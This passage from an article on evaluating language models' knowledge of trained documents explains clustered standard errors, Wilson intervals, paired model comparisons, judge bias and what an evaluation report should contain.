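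Exact match widens the gap here because it grades only the closed-book answers, while the more lenient judge grades the completions. In Jiang and colleagues' film experiment, where each metric scored both the closed-book and the with-document answers, the choice of metric changed the gap by only a few points. Exact match also understates the model's gain from training, with 90 more correct answers instead of 112.

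### Questions about one document are not independent

The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary if the team had drawn a different sample of questions. For an accuracy *A* on *n* independent questions, it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

A score of 37.9% on 340 questions has a standard error of 2.6 points if the questions are independent. But a model may learn one report well and another badly, so its results on questions about the same report tend to agree. Five correct answers about one report are therefore weaker evidence of the model's overall knowledge than five about different reports.

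Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. Suppose the model correctly answers $k_c$ of the $m_c$ questions about document *c*. At its average accuracy *A*, it would have answered $m_c A$ of them correctly. The clustered error combines the differences between these two numbers across all documents:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (k_c - m_c A)^2}$$

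These differences, and therefore the standard error, are larger if the model tends to get most questions about a document right or most of them wrong. If every document has *m* questions and two scores from the same document have correlation *ρ*, the standard error is about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times the ordinary one.

Jiang and colleagues asked about 1,260 questions on 256 documents. At 30% accuracy, the standard error would be about 1.3 points if the questions were independent, and about 1.9 points if we assume a correlation of 0.3 between answers to questions on the same document. The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) would widen from 27.5–32.5% to 26.3–33.7%. The same correlation would raise the standard error in the invented example from 2.6 to 3.7 points, for an interval of about 31% to 45%.

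The assumed correlation of 0.3 is plausible but far from certain. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The clustered error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both reading tests with several questions per passage. It was 1.88 times on MGSM, which contains each mathematics problem in several languages. By the approximate formula above, these ratios correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 for RACE-H, 0.5 for DROP and 0.3 for MGSM. None of the three tests measures recall of newly learned documents, so a tester should calculate the clustered error from the actual scores.

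Because of clustering, adding questions from new reports reduces the standard error more than adding the same number of questions from existing reports. With a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of questions per report would reduce the standard error in the example from 3.7 to 3.4 points, while doubling the number of reports would reduce it to 2.6.

### What the interval covers

The clustered interval estimates how well the model would do on other reports like these. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two need different error bars. For a team that cares only about these 80 reports, the clustered interval would be too wide because it allows for the choice of reports.

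The usual 95% confidence interval can be too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 independent questions, the usual intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals adjusted for clustered questions also contained it less than 95% of the time in small samples, while a Bayesian model that allowed for the clusters did well.

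The usual formula fails when a model gets every question wrong, as an untrained model may on invented documents, because it gives a standard error of zero. For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions. If none of 340 answers is correct, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 1.1%.

None of these intervals accounts for the judge's mistakes. In the example, people checked every closed-book verdict, but larger tests have to rely on a human-checked sample, and its limited size adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that raw judge scores are generally biased and that papers often report them without any interval.

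### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose the team trains a second model on paraphrases of the same reports, and it answers 150 of the 340 questions, or 44.1%, which is 6.2 points higher than the first model's score. If the two scores are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.8 points, even before adjusting for clustering, and an interval from −1.2 to 13.6 points. The interval includes zero, so the models could be equally good.

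But both models answered the same questions, so the team can compare their results on each one:

| | Second model correct | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model correct | 115 | 14 |
| First model wrong | 35 | 176 |

The models differ on only 49 questions, and the second model is right on 35 of them. The team subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and calculates the standard error of those differences. It is 2.0 points if the differences are independent, or 2.9 if differences from the same report have a correlation of 0.3. With the larger standard error, the interval is 0.6 to 11.8 points, so the second model is probably better, though perhaps by very little.

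Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both models. If a sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. Miller gives the relation for two models *A* and *B* as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A, s_B)$$

so the benefit grows with the correlation between the models' scores.

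The same method can compare a model before and after training. The trained model correctly answers 114 questions that the untrained model missed and misses two that the untrained model got right, a net gain of 32.9 percentage points. If we assume the same correlation within clusters as before, the interval for this gain is about 26 to 40 points.

Sampling several answers per question can reduce the error further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation in their answers usually added more noise to the difference than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers could only detect differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing and averaging over many answers lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The answers to each question must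 be averaged into a single score, because counting them as separate questions would understate the error. Wang's analysis doesn't account for clusters, so a test on documents still needs to adjust for them.

A tester can also estimate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time requires 969 independent questions. With 4.25 questions per document and a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises to about 1,900 questions on 450 documents. The invented test is therefore far too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably.

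Comparing more than two models raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and if the 15 tests were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false difference at the usual 5% threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and recommends both pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons.

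The judge's errors may also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against correcting every model's score with error rates measured on one shared sample unless there is evidence that the rates are the same across models. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

### What the report must contain

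Publishing the questions makes a measurement easier to repeat, but later models may train on them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, therefore recommends keeping some test data private. The team could publish part of its test and share the rest with other evaluators on request. For them to repeat the measurement, they need:

1. The source and held-out documents, their dates and the method of choosing them.
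2. The exact model version and training settings, including the number of passes, the learning rate and any question–answer pairs mixed into the training.
3. All the drafted questions and reference answers, the filtering rules, and the number of questions removed under each rule.
4. The full prompts, worked examples, temperature, reasoning setting, number of answers per question, treatment of refusals, and code version.
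5. Perplexity to three decimal places and the answer-token loss, before and after training.
6. With-document, completion and closed-book results for the trained and untrained models, with the two-by-two table and the results on held-out documents.
7. Exact-match scores alongside the judge's, with the judge's version and prompt, the results of the human audit, and a statement of whether the scores are corrected.
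8. The number of documents as well as questions, clustered standard errors, and paired differences for every comparison.
9. Every answer and verdict, labelled by question and document, so that another team can recalculate the results.
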